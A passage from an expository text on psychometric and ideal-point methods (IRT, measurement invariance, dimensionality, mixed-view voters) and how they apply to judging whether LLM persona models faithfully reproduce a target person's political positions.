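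Language models seem to share habits that could cause this. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which 18 models resembled each other more than they resembled people. In another study it cites, GPT-3.5 put exam questions in nearly the human order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its difficulty values had a typical error of 1.90 on questions that ranged only from −2 to 2. Difficulty is the exam equivalent of a cutpoint, so a scale calibrated on models can order its items correctly and still misplace most of them.

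Better prompts can reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated 536 school students taking a 15-question test on fractions. When the prompts did not describe the student, the question difficulties estimated from one Gemini model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the human ones and a typical error of 6.31. When the prompts listed which skills each student had mastered, drawn at random, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30. Matching the mix of skills to that of real students, which required data from those students, raised the correlation to 0.90 and reduced the error to 0.90. This was the largest improvement among the eight model configurations tested.

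### Citizens and legislators on one scale

Political scientists have tried to put two very different groups on one scale. In 1963, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes correlated legislators' opinions with those of their constituents. Christopher Achen later objected that a high correlation doesn't show that the two are close. If every legislator were two units to the right of their district, the correlation would be perfect even though every district would be badly represented.

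To measure closeness, Bafumi and Herron used a 2006 internet survey in which people took positions on real bills as if they were members of Congress. They combined the answers with congressional votes from 2005 to 2008 and President George W. Bush's public positions. The resulting matrix had 8,848 rows, 4,391 columns and about 1.65 million recorded choices. House and Senate votes on identical compromise bills helped link the two chambers, as did four members who moved from one to the other.

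They found that members of Congress were much more extreme than voters. Fewer than 10% of voters represented by a House member of their own party were further from the centre than that member. When a seat changed parties, the new member was usually about as extreme as the old one but on the other side, so moderate voters were "leapfrogged". The same happened nationally when control of the House changed in the 2006 election, as its median member went from the right of the median voter to the left.

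The voters' positions looked sensible in other ways, correlating at 0.77 with their party identification. But half the respondents had answered 15 or fewer items. Bafumi and Herron were confident in summaries such as the median voter's position, but not in individual voters' positions.

The comparison also assumes that each bill has the same α and β for voters and legislators, as Bafumi and Herron acknowledge. This is a strong assumption, because a legislator may know that an energy bill is really about which districts get the money, while a survey respondent sees a one-sentence description and has nothing at stake. Lewis and Tausanovitch tested the assumption on Bafumi and Herron's data and on an earlier survey by Stephen Jessee, in which people answered questions based on 27 Senate votes. They fitted one model that gave the shared items the same α and β in both groups and another that let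 these values differ. The table gives the share of answers to the shared items that each model predicted correctly.

| | Items forced to be the same | Items allowed to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Jessee's survey: senators | 81.4% | 88.3% |
| Jessee's survey: citizens | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Bafumi and Herron: elected officials | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Bafumi and Herron: citizens | 81.9% | 82.0% |

Forcing both groups to share item parameters barely changed the results for citizens but worsened those for politicians by six or seven percentage points. Citizens far outnumbered politicians, so the shared parameters fit the citizens better. In a study with more persona models than people, the shared parameters would fit the people worse.

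With this much data, a statistical test can reject the assumption even if the differences are too small to matter. Lewis and Tausanovitch therefore also measured how far they could shift the politicians' positions, or change their spread, before the fit worsened further by as much as it had when they forced the items to match. In Jessee's data, they could shift all the senators by half a standard deviation or nearly double their spread. In Bafumi and Herron's, they could shift the politicians by a quarter of a standard deviation, or halve or double their spread.

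These ranges are not confidence intervals. If the items worked the same way in both groups, a loss of fit that large would be overwhelming evidence against such a move. The argument is that anyone willing to overlook the first loss has little reason to object to the second. It especially weakens the finding that legislators are more extreme than voters, because halving the legislators' spread would bring many of them much closer to their constituents.

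Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warned that the standard joint method could produce misleading positions, and proposed a check. The analyst estimates the item parameters separately for each group, then uses the legislators' parameters to place the citizens and the citizens' parameters to place the legislators. If the positions are similar to those from the joint analysis, the choice of method matters little. The same check would work for persona models and people.

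Jessee's test gives one answer for the whole group, but only some citizens may use the items as legislators do. Shiraito, Lo and Olivella (2023), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Model for Detecting Differential Item Functioning*, reanalysed the data from Jessee's 2016 paper, which cover 32,800 survey respondents and 550 members of Congress. Their method kept the legislators in one group with common item parameters and used each citizen's answers to place them in that group or another. It placed 73% of the citizens with the legislators.

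This result is more hopeful than Lewis and Tausanovitch's because it suggests that most citizens can be compared with legislators. Shiraito and colleagues caution that their method tends to find more groups than exist, so some of the 27% may be comparable too. Researchers could apply the method to persona models, with people as the fixed group, to identify the personas for which a distance from the target is meaningful.

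### When an item works differently for two groups

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when two groups at the same position answer an item differently. Suppose a target and a persona model both think the right minimum wage is 11 dollars, and an item proposes raising it from 10 to 14. The target votes no, because 10 is closer to 11. But if the language model has outdated information and treats the current wage as 7 dollars, the persona votes yes, because 14 is closer to 11 than 7 is. The cutpoint, midway between the proposed wage and what each takes to be the current wage, is 12 dollars for the target and 10.50 for the persona, so the item makes them look different even though their values are identical.

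Measurement invariance is the absence of such differences. Formally, people or models at the same position must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, illustrate it with a model for graded answers:

answer = α + λθ + error

Here the intercept α is the average answer at position zero, and the loading λ (lambda) plays the same role as discrimination. Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, each stricter than the last.

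| Level | What the groups must share | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which dimension | The overall structure |
| Metric | Loadings as well | The spread of positions |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average positions |
| Residual | The amount of error as well | Raw scores |

Measuring the ideal point distance between a persona model and its target requires scalar invariance. With metric invariance alone, the analyst could say that the personas are less spread out than the people, but not that they are further to the left.

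If only a few items have different parameters across groups, the analyst can estimate those items' parameters separately for each group and use the rest as the bridge. This works only if the remaining items have the same parameters in every group. If every item is shifted by the same amount in the same direction, comparing the items with each other will not reveal the shift.

### A tendency to say yes

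Suppose a persona model is more inclined than people to say yes, whatever the question. In the five-item example, the probability of a yes was logistic(2(θ − c)), and yes was always the right-wing answer. The number inside the brackets of the logistic function is called the logit. If the persona's tendency adds 1 to every logit, then:

2(θ − c) + 1 = 2((θ + 0.5) − c)

The persona answers exactly as a person half a unit further to the right would. An analyst would therefore place it 0.5 units too far right, and its person fit would be normal. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

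The solution is to include items on which yes is the left-wing answer. For these, the probability of a yes is logistic(−2(θ − c)), and adding 1 to the logit gives:

−2(θ − c) + 1 = −2((θ − 0.5) − c)

These items make the persona look 0.5 too far left. With equal numbers of both kinds at each of the five cutpoints, the two errors roughly cancel. Given enough such items, a persona whose true position is 1 would appear at 0.99, and one whose true position is 2 would appear at 1.94. The errors don't cancel exactly because more cutpoints lie on one side of these personas than on the other.

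Balanced items also make the tendency to say yes easy to detect. For the persona at 1, the items where yes is the right-wing answer would give a position of 1.5 on their own, and the items where yes is the left-wing answer would give 0.5. If the target tends to say yes, a faithful persona should show a similar gap, so the gap is worth calculating for the target too. A tendency that the persona and the target share has little effect on the distance between them, even if a yes has the same political direction on every item, because it moves both by the same amount.

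On a balanced set of items, a persona that says yes to everything gives as many left-wing answers as right-wing ones, so it ends up at zero and looks like a moderate. Sühr and colleagues make the same point about personality tests. Many of these tests include reversed items, so repeating one answer throughout gives an average score near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. Some language models do answer this way. A person-fit statistic would detect such a persona, because saying yes to both the most left-wing and the most right-wing proposals is very unlikely at any position.

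### Correcting for different uses of a rating scale

Surveys often ask people to place themselves on a scale, such as one from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Two people with the same views may choose different numbers because they have different ideas of what the numbers mean. Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, which John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey introduced in 1977, corrects for this using each person's ratings of well-known politicians or parties. It assumes that a rating is:

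rating = a + b × true position + error

Here a and b describe how that person uses the scale. Suppose the Democratic Party is at −1 and the Republican Party is at 1. In practice, the method estimates these positions from everyone's ratings. A target rates the parties 2 and 6, so a is 4 and b is 2. A persona model rates them 4 and 7, so a is 5.5 and b is 1.5. Both place themselves at 5. Correcting for how each uses the scale puts the target at (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 and the persona at (5 − 5.5)/1.5 = −0.33, so they are 0.83 units apart and on different sides of the centre.

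*Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) presents a Bayesian version that overcomes some shortcomings of the original method. But the basic method assumes that everyone sees the politicians in the same way. If the target really believes the Democrats are far to the left and the persona does not, the method treats this as a difference in how they use the rating scale.

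One way to relax that assumption is to use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a politician who wants higher taxes and fewer restrictions on abortion. Everyone reads the same description, so if two respondents rate it differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Jessee (2021), in *Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, added vignettes to the Aldrich-McKelvey approach and found that most of the variation in Americans' ratings of political figures did not come from different uses of the scale.

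A faithful persona should reproduce its target's view of the parties, so the original method could remove real disagreements between the persona and its target along with the artificial ones. Vignettes are safer, provided the language model and the target understand the descriptions the same way.

### Do human scales work for language models?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human psychological tests on language models. They compare the practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, test designers choose and calibrate items on a particular human population, and the calibration may not hold for anything outside it. They also argue that a trait such as extraversion summarises how people think, feel and behave, and may not exist in a language model at all.

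The second objection matters less for measuring value fidelity, because a researcher who places a persona model at −0.5 claims only that it answers as a person at −0.5 would. The first objection still applies in full, because if the items work differently for the model, that claim is false and the position will not predict the model's other answers. Sühr and colleagues recommend testing for measurement invariance before interpreting any score.

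*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests in four preregistered studies. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the age, gender and ethnicity of about 300 imaginary British adults per study, had it fill in a questionnaire as each of them, and compared its answers with those of real samples. Two of the questionnaires already existed. The researchers developed the other two from simulated answers before giving them to people.

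Configural and metric invariance held in all four studies, but scalar invariance held only for the two new questionnaires. For the two existing ones, the simulated and real samples had similar loadings, but an analyst could not have measured the distance between their average positions. The distributions and variances of the scores also differed between the simulated and real samples. Some of the difference in variance may come from the design, since each simulated person's answers were averaged over three versions of the prompt, which removes some random variation.

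The new questionnaires may have succeeded partly because the researchers used the language model's answers to settle each questionnaire's structure, which may have favoured items that the model handled consistently. Researchers who study persona models usually have to use questions that people have already answered, like those in the two existing questionnaires. None of the four studies tested a political scale or gave the model detailed information about a real individual, so they don't show whether richer persona models would pass the scalar test on political items.

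## How many dimensions a person's positions need

Even if every item works the same way for a persona model and its target, a single position may describe neither of them well. Someone who is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration ends up in the middle of a one-dimensional scale, alongside people who are moderate on both. A persona model could match that person's position and still get both issues wrong.

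### What a dimension is

In an ideal point model, a dimension is a coordinate on which respondents can differ. With two dimensions, each respondent has two positions, θ₁ and θ₂, and each item has two discriminations:

P(yes) = logistic(α + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂)

A question about income tax might have a large β₁ and a β₂ near zero, and a question about abortion the reverse.

One dimension can cover several topics. If everyone who wants lower taxes also wants less immigration, a person's position on a single dimension predicts both opinions. In a country where the two opinions are unrelated, the same questions need two dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the respondents as well as the questions. Political scientists use Philip Converse's term "constraint" for how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others.

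### How analysts choose the number

Adding a dimension almost always improves the fit to the answers already collected, so the analyst has to decide whether the improvement is worthwhile. One way to judge this is to count how many answers the model classifies correctly. In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) did this for 10.4 million individual votes cast in the U.S. Congress between 1789 and 1985. One dimension classified about 80% of them correctly, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third dimension added one more point and required 77,479 extra parameters.

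Guessing that every House member voted with the majority would have been right 66.7% of the time, so a model's classification percentages need to be compared with that baseline. Poole and Rosenthal therefore also use the proportional reduction in error, which is one minus the model's errors divided by the number of votes on the losing side. The first dimension of their two-dimensional House model alone classified 84.3% of votes correctly, making about 53% fewer errors than the guess. The second dimension alone classified 70.8% correctly, making about 12% fewer errors.

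A stricter test is to hold out some of the answers, fit the model to the rest, and check how much probability the model gives to the held-out ones. A dimension that captures only noise in the answers used for fitting won't help predict the held-out ones and may make those predictions worse.

Information criteria get a similar result without hiding any answers, by penalizing each extra parameter. Suppose 100 people answer 50 items. A second dimension adds about 100 positions and 50 discriminations, or 150 parameters. To justify the second dimension under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the logarithm of the probability of all 5,000 answers has to rise by more than 150. Under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), it has to rise by more than 150 × ln(5,000)/2, or about 640. If the one-dimensional model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 0.60, the second dimension would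 have to raise it to about 0.62 under AIC and 0.68 under BIC. In studies of this size, the two criteria will often select different numbers of dimensions.

Analysts can also look at the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between items. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the answers lies along one direction. In parallel analysis, they keep only the directions whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size.

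The participation ratio summarises all the eigenvalues (λ) in one number:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It can be read as an effective number of dimensions, with the minor ones counting for less. For eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 1, it is 5²/(9 + 1 + 1) = 25/11, or about 2.3. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

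If we know only the largest eigenvalue's share of the total, p, we can still bound the participation ratio between 1/p and 1/p². In Park and colleagues' data, p was 14% for people and 43% for persona models with demographic prompts, so the ratio was at least 7.1 for the people and at most 5.4 for those personas. For personas with interviews and surveys, p was 24% and the ratio was between 4.2 and 17.4, so we can't tell from these limits whether richer prompts closed the gap.

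A high participation ratio isn't evidence of complex opinions, though. If a very large group answered 50 questions by flipping coins, every direction would account for about the same share of the variation, and the ratio would be close to 50.

### Why one or two dimensions describe Congress

Poole and Rosenthal considered whether a legislature with more dimensions could have produced their one-dimensional result. If legislators and votes had been spread evenly over two equally important dimensions, with the error rate they found, one dimension would have classified only 69% of votes correctly, but it classified about 80% correctly.

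They also split the 1,540 votes of the 95th House (1977 to 1978) into four groups by subject and scaled each group separately. Distances between pairs of legislators correlated at around 0.9 between any two of the groups covering government management, social welfare, and a mix of subjects that included agriculture and civil liberties. Correlations between these groups and the fourth, foreign and defence policy, were lower, at 0.7 to 0.8. The second dimension mattered most from about 1939 to 1970, when civil rights divided Northern and Southern Democrats.

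Legislators' beliefs may still have more than one dimension. Poole and Rosenthal suggest interpreting the first dimension as running from strong loyalty to one party to strong loyalty to the other, and the second as separating liberals from conservatives within each party. Rotating the map by about 45 degrees gives one axis for ideology and another for party loyalty, and both descriptions fit the votes equally well.

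Other methods also find a large role for party. Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, grouped legislators with similar voting records, removed the patterns the groups explained, and looked for new groups in what remained. Party dominated the first round. In the two Senates where they describe a clear second round, the new groups divided members by issue instead. They also cite James Heckman and James Snyder, who used a different statistical model and concluded that explaining roll call votes usually takes at least five dimensions.

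The agenda can also affect how many dimensions appear in the votes. Party leaders have a lot of control over what reaches the floor, and they have good reason to hold back proposals that would split their own party, which are the ones most likely to reveal a second dimension. Poole and Rosenthal tested a related idea, that Congresses dealing with a wider range of subjects would look less one-dimensional, and found no support for it. But the range of subjects varied little between Congresses, and their test could not detect divisive proposals that leaders had kept off the floor.

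One dimension may therefore be enough to compare a persona model of a senator with her voting record, but it may not be enough to compare the model with her beliefs or to predict how she would vote on a bill her party's leaders have never allowed to reach the floor.

### Letting a position change with the issue

An ordinary second dimension has no label, so the analyst has to work out what it means after fitting the model. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, instead give each lawmaker one general position and a separate adjustment for each issue. In the notation used so far:

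P(yes) = logistic(α + β(θ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))

Here w is the share of the bill devoted to an issue, and z is how far the lawmaker's position on that issue departs from their general position. Gerrish and Blei estimated the shares from the text of each bill, using a statistical model that links words to 74 subject labels from the Congressional Research Service. Their prior pulls most values of z towards zero, because they expected each lawmaker to depart from their general position on only a few issues.

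Suppose a lawmaker's general position is 1.0, with an adjustment of −0.8 on health and 0.2 on taxation. On a bill that is 60% about health and 40% about taxation, her adjusted position is 1.0 − 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.6. If the bill's cutpoint is 0.8 and yes is the right-wing vote, the ordinary model predicts that she votes yes, while the adjusted model predicts that she votes no.

Gerrish and Blei fitted the adjusted model to 1.2 million votes from 1999 to 2010. It fitted some individual cases much better than the ordinary model did. On a resolution recognising the AmeriCorps service programme, the number of votes it got wrong fell from 31 of 408 to one. For Ron Paul, a Texas Republican who opposed military involvement abroad, the share of votes fitted correctly rose from 83.8% to 87.9%.

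Adding issue-specific positions to each lawmaker's general position barely improved the predictions overall. Gerrish and Blei hid a sixth of the votes at a time and predicted them from the rest. In the 2009–2010 House, the typical probability that the model gave to a hidden vote rose from about 92.6% to 92.7%. The largest gain in any House, for 2001–2002, was from 85.7% to 86.0%. The subject labels did help somewhat, since shuffling them between bills made the predictions worse. But for most lawmakers on most votes, the general position was enough to predict the vote.

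The biggest improvements in the 2009–2010 House came on procedural matters such as when Congress should adjourn, where Democrats moved further left and Republicans further right than their general positions implied. Gerrish and Blei connect this to the theory that the majority party works like a cartel, whose members support their leaders' control of procedure whatever they think of the policies. Lawmakers are unlikely to have deep convictions about adjournment, so the issue where a separate position helped most largely reflected party discipline.

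For persona models, the adjustments could show which issues a persona gets wrong. But when each issue has only a few questions, the prior would again make the persona and the target look more alike than their answers justify.

### People with strong but mixed views

Ordinary people are less consistently left-wing or right-wing than members of Congress. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that this changes what their ideal points mean, because the scale measures how consistently someone takes one side and is a poor measure of how extreme their views are on any issue. A voter with an extreme left-wing view on one issue and an extreme right-wing view on another gives one left-wing and one right-wing answer, so she scores as a moderate. A legislator with mildly conservative views on both issues gives two right-wing answers and scores as an extremist.

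He tested this with questions on 12 issues, each offering seven concrete policies. Option 3 was the typical Democratic position, option 5 the typical Republican one, and options 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than almost any member of Congress supported. Respondents also answered 21 ordinary yes-or-no questions, which he used to estimate their ideal points. If those ideal points measured extremity, people near the ends of the scale should have chosen extreme policies more often than people in the middle, but they did not.

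Broockman gave the same seven-point questions to a group of state legislators. On the typical question, 18% of both the public and the legislators chose the moderate option. About 45% of the public chose one of the four extreme options, and the legislators were slightly less likely to do so. But when he averaged each person's answers, the public looked moderate and the legislators looked polarised. He concludes that Bafumi and Herron's contrast between extreme politicians and moderate voters may be largely a product of the scale. His legislators were a convenience sample and the results depend on how his team wrote the options, so he presents this as a reason to doubt the contrast rather than a final refutation.

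Averaging a person's positions across issues can even reverse a judgement about representation. In a district of five voters, each voter could hold liberal views on three of five issues and conservative views on the other two, with three voters taking the liberal side of every issue. A representative who votes liberal on all five issues would agree with the majority every time, but she would be to the left of every voter on an ideological scale.

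If Broockman is right, a persona model that gives moderate answers to everything could have the same ideal point as a target who holds strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. This is a realistic risk because simulated answers usually vary less than human ones.

### Are most apparent moderates really moderate?

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, take up the same problem and reach a more reassuring answer. They distinguish three kinds of people who might land in the middle of a scale: those with moderate views, those who pay little attention to the questions, and those whose views don't fit a single dimension. Their method is a mixture model, which assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several types and calculates the probability of each type from the answers. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

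P(type given answers) ∝ share of that type in the population × P(answers given type)

Using survey data on almost 300,000 people, Fowler (2022) reports that nearly three quarters of Americans have views that fit a single ideological dimension, and that most of these people are moderate. He also finds that moderates play an important part in choosing candidates and holding them to account. This suggests that moderates are a real group of voters, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because he also found that people whose views don't fit one dimension are especially important in elections.

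Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, object to the mixture model's alternatives to the left-right dimension. The model assumes that respondents whose views do not fit that dimension either answer at random or belong to a single cluster of people with distinctive views. But real people can combine opinions in many ways. If nobody else shares a respondent's combination, the cluster may describe her worse than the ideal point model does, and the mixture model will then classify her as fitting one dimension. In their simulations, this greatly exaggerated how many voters a single dimension describes well.

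Suppose, for example, that there are four items, two on taxes and two on immigration, and yes is always the right-wing answer. Each issue has one item with a cutpoint of −1 and one with a cutpoint of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1. A woman who is firmly right-wing on taxes and firmly left-wing on immigration says yes to both tax items and no to both immigration items. If ideal points follow a standard normal distribution, the one-dimensional model gives this pattern a probability of about 2.9%.

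Now suppose that just as many people hold the opposite combination. A single cluster has to cover both groups, so the probability of a yes in that cluster is one half on every item, and her pattern has a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. The cluster describes her better than the ideal point model, which gives her pattern a probability of 2.9%. But if the mixture model estimates that three quarters of people fit one dimension and one quarter belong to the cluster, it multiplies 2.9% by 0.75 and 6.25% by 0.25. Comparing the two products gives her a 58% chance of fitting one dimension. A model with a separate cluster for each combination would classify her easily, since almost everyone in her cluster would answer as she does.

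Asking more questions helps, since with eight items of the same kind the probability that she fits one dimension falls to about 42%. The choice of items also matters. If every cutpoint were at zero, a person at the exact centre would have a 50% chance of saying yes to each item, and all 16 patterns of answers to four items would be equally likely. The answers could not distinguish a centrist from someone with strong mixed views or someone flipping a coin. To tell them apart, a survey needs proposals that a centrist would reject, including some on the far left and some on the far right.

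Fowler and colleagues are right that a mixed record doesn't prove someone has extreme or confused views, and a large survey can identify some people who really are in the middle. Broockman and Lauderdale question how many there are. The share of apparent moderates who support centrist policies remains uncertain until researchers test the method against a wider range of alternatives. Someone building a persona model of a particular "moderate" can avoid the problem by looking at that person's answers issue by issue.

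### Weak constraint or several dimensions

People's answers to different questions may correlate only weakly for at least three reasons. People may have a single ideology and apply it erratically. They may have positions on several dimensions, such as economics and religion. Or they may have stable opinions on each issue that predict little else about them. The first and third are cases of weak constraint, and adding a few more dimensions doesn't help in either case. William Marble and Matthew Tyler's 2022 work on the structure of political choices is about distinguishing weak constraint from multidimensionality.

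Predicting held-out answers can distinguish the second explanation from the other two. Suppose a survey has five questions on economics and five on religion. If people's positions really have two dimensions, a hidden answer about religion will be much easier to predict from the other four religion answers than from the economics answers, and a two-dimensional model will predict hidden answers better than a one-dimensional one. If people have one ideology and a lot of random error, adding a second dimension won't improve the predictions.

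To tell erratic answers from stable opinions on single issues, researchers have to ask the same question twice. Broockman did this with 515 people. Answers to the same question correlated at 0.56 over time on average, but answers to different questions correlated at only 0.13. If one ideology and random error explained everything, the two figures should have been similar. Dividing 0.13 by 0.56 gives a rough estimate of the correlation between issues without random error, about 0.23. This low correlation fits the large share of stable, question-specific opinion that Ahn and colleagues found.

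Broockman argues that adding dimensions does not solve the problem with ideal points. A model with two or three dimensions still assumes that a few positions determine a person's opinion on everything. In the extreme case, each issue would need its own dimension, and the distance between ideal points would compare positions issue by issue.

A persona model doesn't need to reproduce its target's random errors, but it should reproduce its target's stable opinions. An ideal point model treats both as error, so we can't tell from its distances whether the persona has captured those opinions.

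### What the number of dimensions does to fidelity

Suppose a target's position is −1 on economics and +1 on immigration, where negative numbers are left-wing. The table compares four persona models with this target. The one-dimensional position is the average of the two coordinates. Expected agreement is calculated for yes-or-no items, half on each issue, with a cutpoint of zero and a discrimination of 2.

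| Persona model | Position | Gap in one dimension | Distance in two dimensions | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (−1, +1) | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Centrist | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| Opposite views | (+1, −1) | 0 | 2.83 | 21% |
| Consistently right-wing | (+1, +1) | 1 | 2.00 | 50% |

The persona with opposite views has the same average as the target but is 2.83 units away, since √(2² + 2²) = √8. On a one-dimensional scale it looks just as faithful as the exact copy, and more faithful than the consistently right-wing persona, which matches the target on immigration. Raw agreement is the better measure in this case because it gives the persona with opposite views the lowest score of the four.

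The mix of questions can also change a one-dimensional result. If three quarters of the questions were about economics and the scale weighted them accordingly, the target would be at −0.5 and the persona with opposite views at +0.5. The gap would grow from zero to one even though neither's views had changed.

Each dimension needs its own items, so dividing a fixed number of items among more dimensions makes a perfect copy appear farther from its target. In the earlier example with 50 items on one dimension, the copy appeared about a quarter of a unit away on average. If the same 50 items were divided equally, it would appear about 0.6 units away with two dimensions and about 1.6 units away with five. Distances from models with different numbers of dimensions are therefore not comparable, and researchers should report how far away a perfect copy would appear.

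For a short questionnaire, a reasonable compromise is to estimate a general position and report agreement separately for each issue. With several hundred items, an analyst can estimate more dimensions or use the issue-adjusted model.

### Simulated respondents have a simpler structure

Language models may need a different number of dimensions than people do. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, covering subjects from anxiety to moral values and authoritarianism. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, so that long questionnaires would not dominate, and looked for directions along which the models differed. The first direction accounted for 47.1% of the variation, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. The participation ratio works out at about 4. If the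 scores were random, the first direction would typically account for only about 8% of the variation.

That main direction doesn't match any trait the questionnaires were written to measure. Plisiecki and colleagues think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and inner experiences, and partly how much it tends to give socially desirable answers. Human ratings of the items support both readings, although the six rated properties explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items related to the main direction. An analyst who put default models and people in the same response matrix could end up with an axis that describes how models talk about themselves.

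When the researchers told the models to answer as a "prototypical human", the variance between models on a typical item fell by about 61%. The items where it fell most were especially informative about a model's position on the main direction. The instruction may therefore remove part of the self-description problem. But every model was imitating the same typical person, so the result doesn't show how well models distinguish between different people. The study also had no human sample for comparison.

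Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide that comparison in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement with work, and job performance. They then asked 37 language models to answer as 100 of these employees, giving the models 11 facts about each person, such as age, education, job role and employer size.

To compare the structure of the answers, they fitted a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on one general factor and on a specific factor shared by a smaller group of items. On all four questionnaires, the general factor accounted for a larger share of the items' common variation for the language models than for people, by 0.08 to 0.12 on average. Its share was 0.45 for people and 0.58 for the models on job performance, and 0.67 for people and 0.76 for the models on attitudes to change.

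The models also blurred distinctions that people made. Each questionnaire had several subscales, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the human data, 33% of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as distinct by a standard test, compared with an average of 67% in the simulated data. Only one of the 37 models matched the human rate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model's answers to every question that sounds relevant may reflect one general impression of the person, such as "hardworking".

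The models exaggerated relationships between the questionnaires too. In people, the indirect effect of attitudes to change on performance, through work engagement, was 0.16, while the median across the models was 0.42. A statistical model that used only the relationships among other employees' answers scored 0.82 on the study's overall measure of similarity, about the same as the best language model's 0.81. The same 100 people's real answers scored 0.89.

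These results come from workplace questionnaires and fairly thin profiles, with all 68 questions in a single prompt. The researchers did not test whether asking the questions separately would restore the missing distinctions. When they showed models examples of real people's answers, the overall gap remained. Richer material did not remove the excess consistency in Park and colleagues' data either, though it did reduce it.

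Researchers should choose the number of dimensions from human answers, before adding any persona models to the data. If they used the personas' answers instead, they might conclude that one dimension is enough, and a persona with the opposite of its target's views could then receive a perfect score.

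## Where ideal point methods misplace human voters

A persona model's distance from its target is a poor measure of faithfulness if the target's estimated position is wrong. Ideal point methods misplace some human voters, mostly for reasons that political scientists understand well. A persona model that shared such a voter's convictions exactly would look unfaithful, while a moderate persona might look like a close match.

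### When both extremes oppose the middle

In the standard model, the probability of a yes vote rises or falls steadily along the scale. If moderate Democrats support a bill and Republicans oppose it, the model predicts that the most left-wing Democrats are even more likely than the moderates to support it. Sometimes they vote no because they think the bill does too little, and the voting record doesn't distinguish their votes from Republican ones.

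The best-known example is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who supports the Green New Deal and wants to abolish the immigration agency ICE. Seo and colleagues point out that her NOMINATE score makes her more conservative than 69% of House Democrats in the 116th Congress (2019–2020). Voteview lists the 24 of her votes that fit her NOMINATE score least well, out of more than 900 votes that the House held. All 24 were no votes. On one bill to fund the government, she was the only Democrat to vote no, and only ten Republicans voted yes.

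So few votes can matter so much because the logistic model weights each vote by its discrimination, which is how well it separates left from right. When many left-wing Democrats defect together, the vote gets a low discrimination and has little effect on their estimated positions. But if only one defects, the vote still separates the parties almost perfectly, so her no counts heavily as evidence that she is a moderate. The same weighting correctly identifies the Republican senator Susan Collins as a moderate.

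Suppose a Democrat whose true position is −2 takes part in 200 party-line votes, each with a cutpoint of zero and a discrimination of 4. She should break with her party about once in 3,000 votes. If she casts five protest votes against her party, the position that best fits her record is −0.92, where a member would break with the party in five of 200 votes on average. A moderate who sincerely disagreed with five of the bills would get the same score.

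The same problem occurs in the Senate. In 2015 Senator Bernie Sanders voted against a bill to roll back parts of the Patriot Act because it did not limit surveillance enough. One Democrat and 30 Republicans also voted against it, nearly all of whom didn't want to limit surveillance at all. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) identifies this vote as one that moved Sanders's estimated position to the right. Based on his votes, he ranked as the 17th most liberal senator, while a model that used only the words of his speeches put him at the far left.

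Speeches are therefore one way to check a suspicious position, but they also introduce errors. The same model made the conservative senator Jeff Sessions look moderate because he often talked about DACA, a programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Liberals mention DACA much more than conservatives do, and the model counted the word without accounting for Sessions's opposition to the programme.

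### Letting support peak in the middle

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, borrowed a solution from psychology called the generalized graded unfolding model. It assumes that people can reject a proposal from either side, so support peaks at some position m and falls in both directions. For a yes-or-no item, let x = θ − m be the voter's distance from the peak, negative if the voter is to the left of it. Then:

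P(yes) = A/(A + B)

A = e^(β(x − τ)) + e^(β(2x − τ))

B = 1 + e^(3βx)

The two terms in B stand for disagreeing from the left and from the right. The 1 dominates for a voter far to the left of the peak, and e^(3βx) dominates for a voter far to the right. The two terms in A stand for agreeing from the left and from the right, and τ (tau) sets how far support extends. If β is 2 and τ is −2, the probability of a yes is 98% at the peak, 89% one unit away on either side, 50% two units away and 12% three units away.

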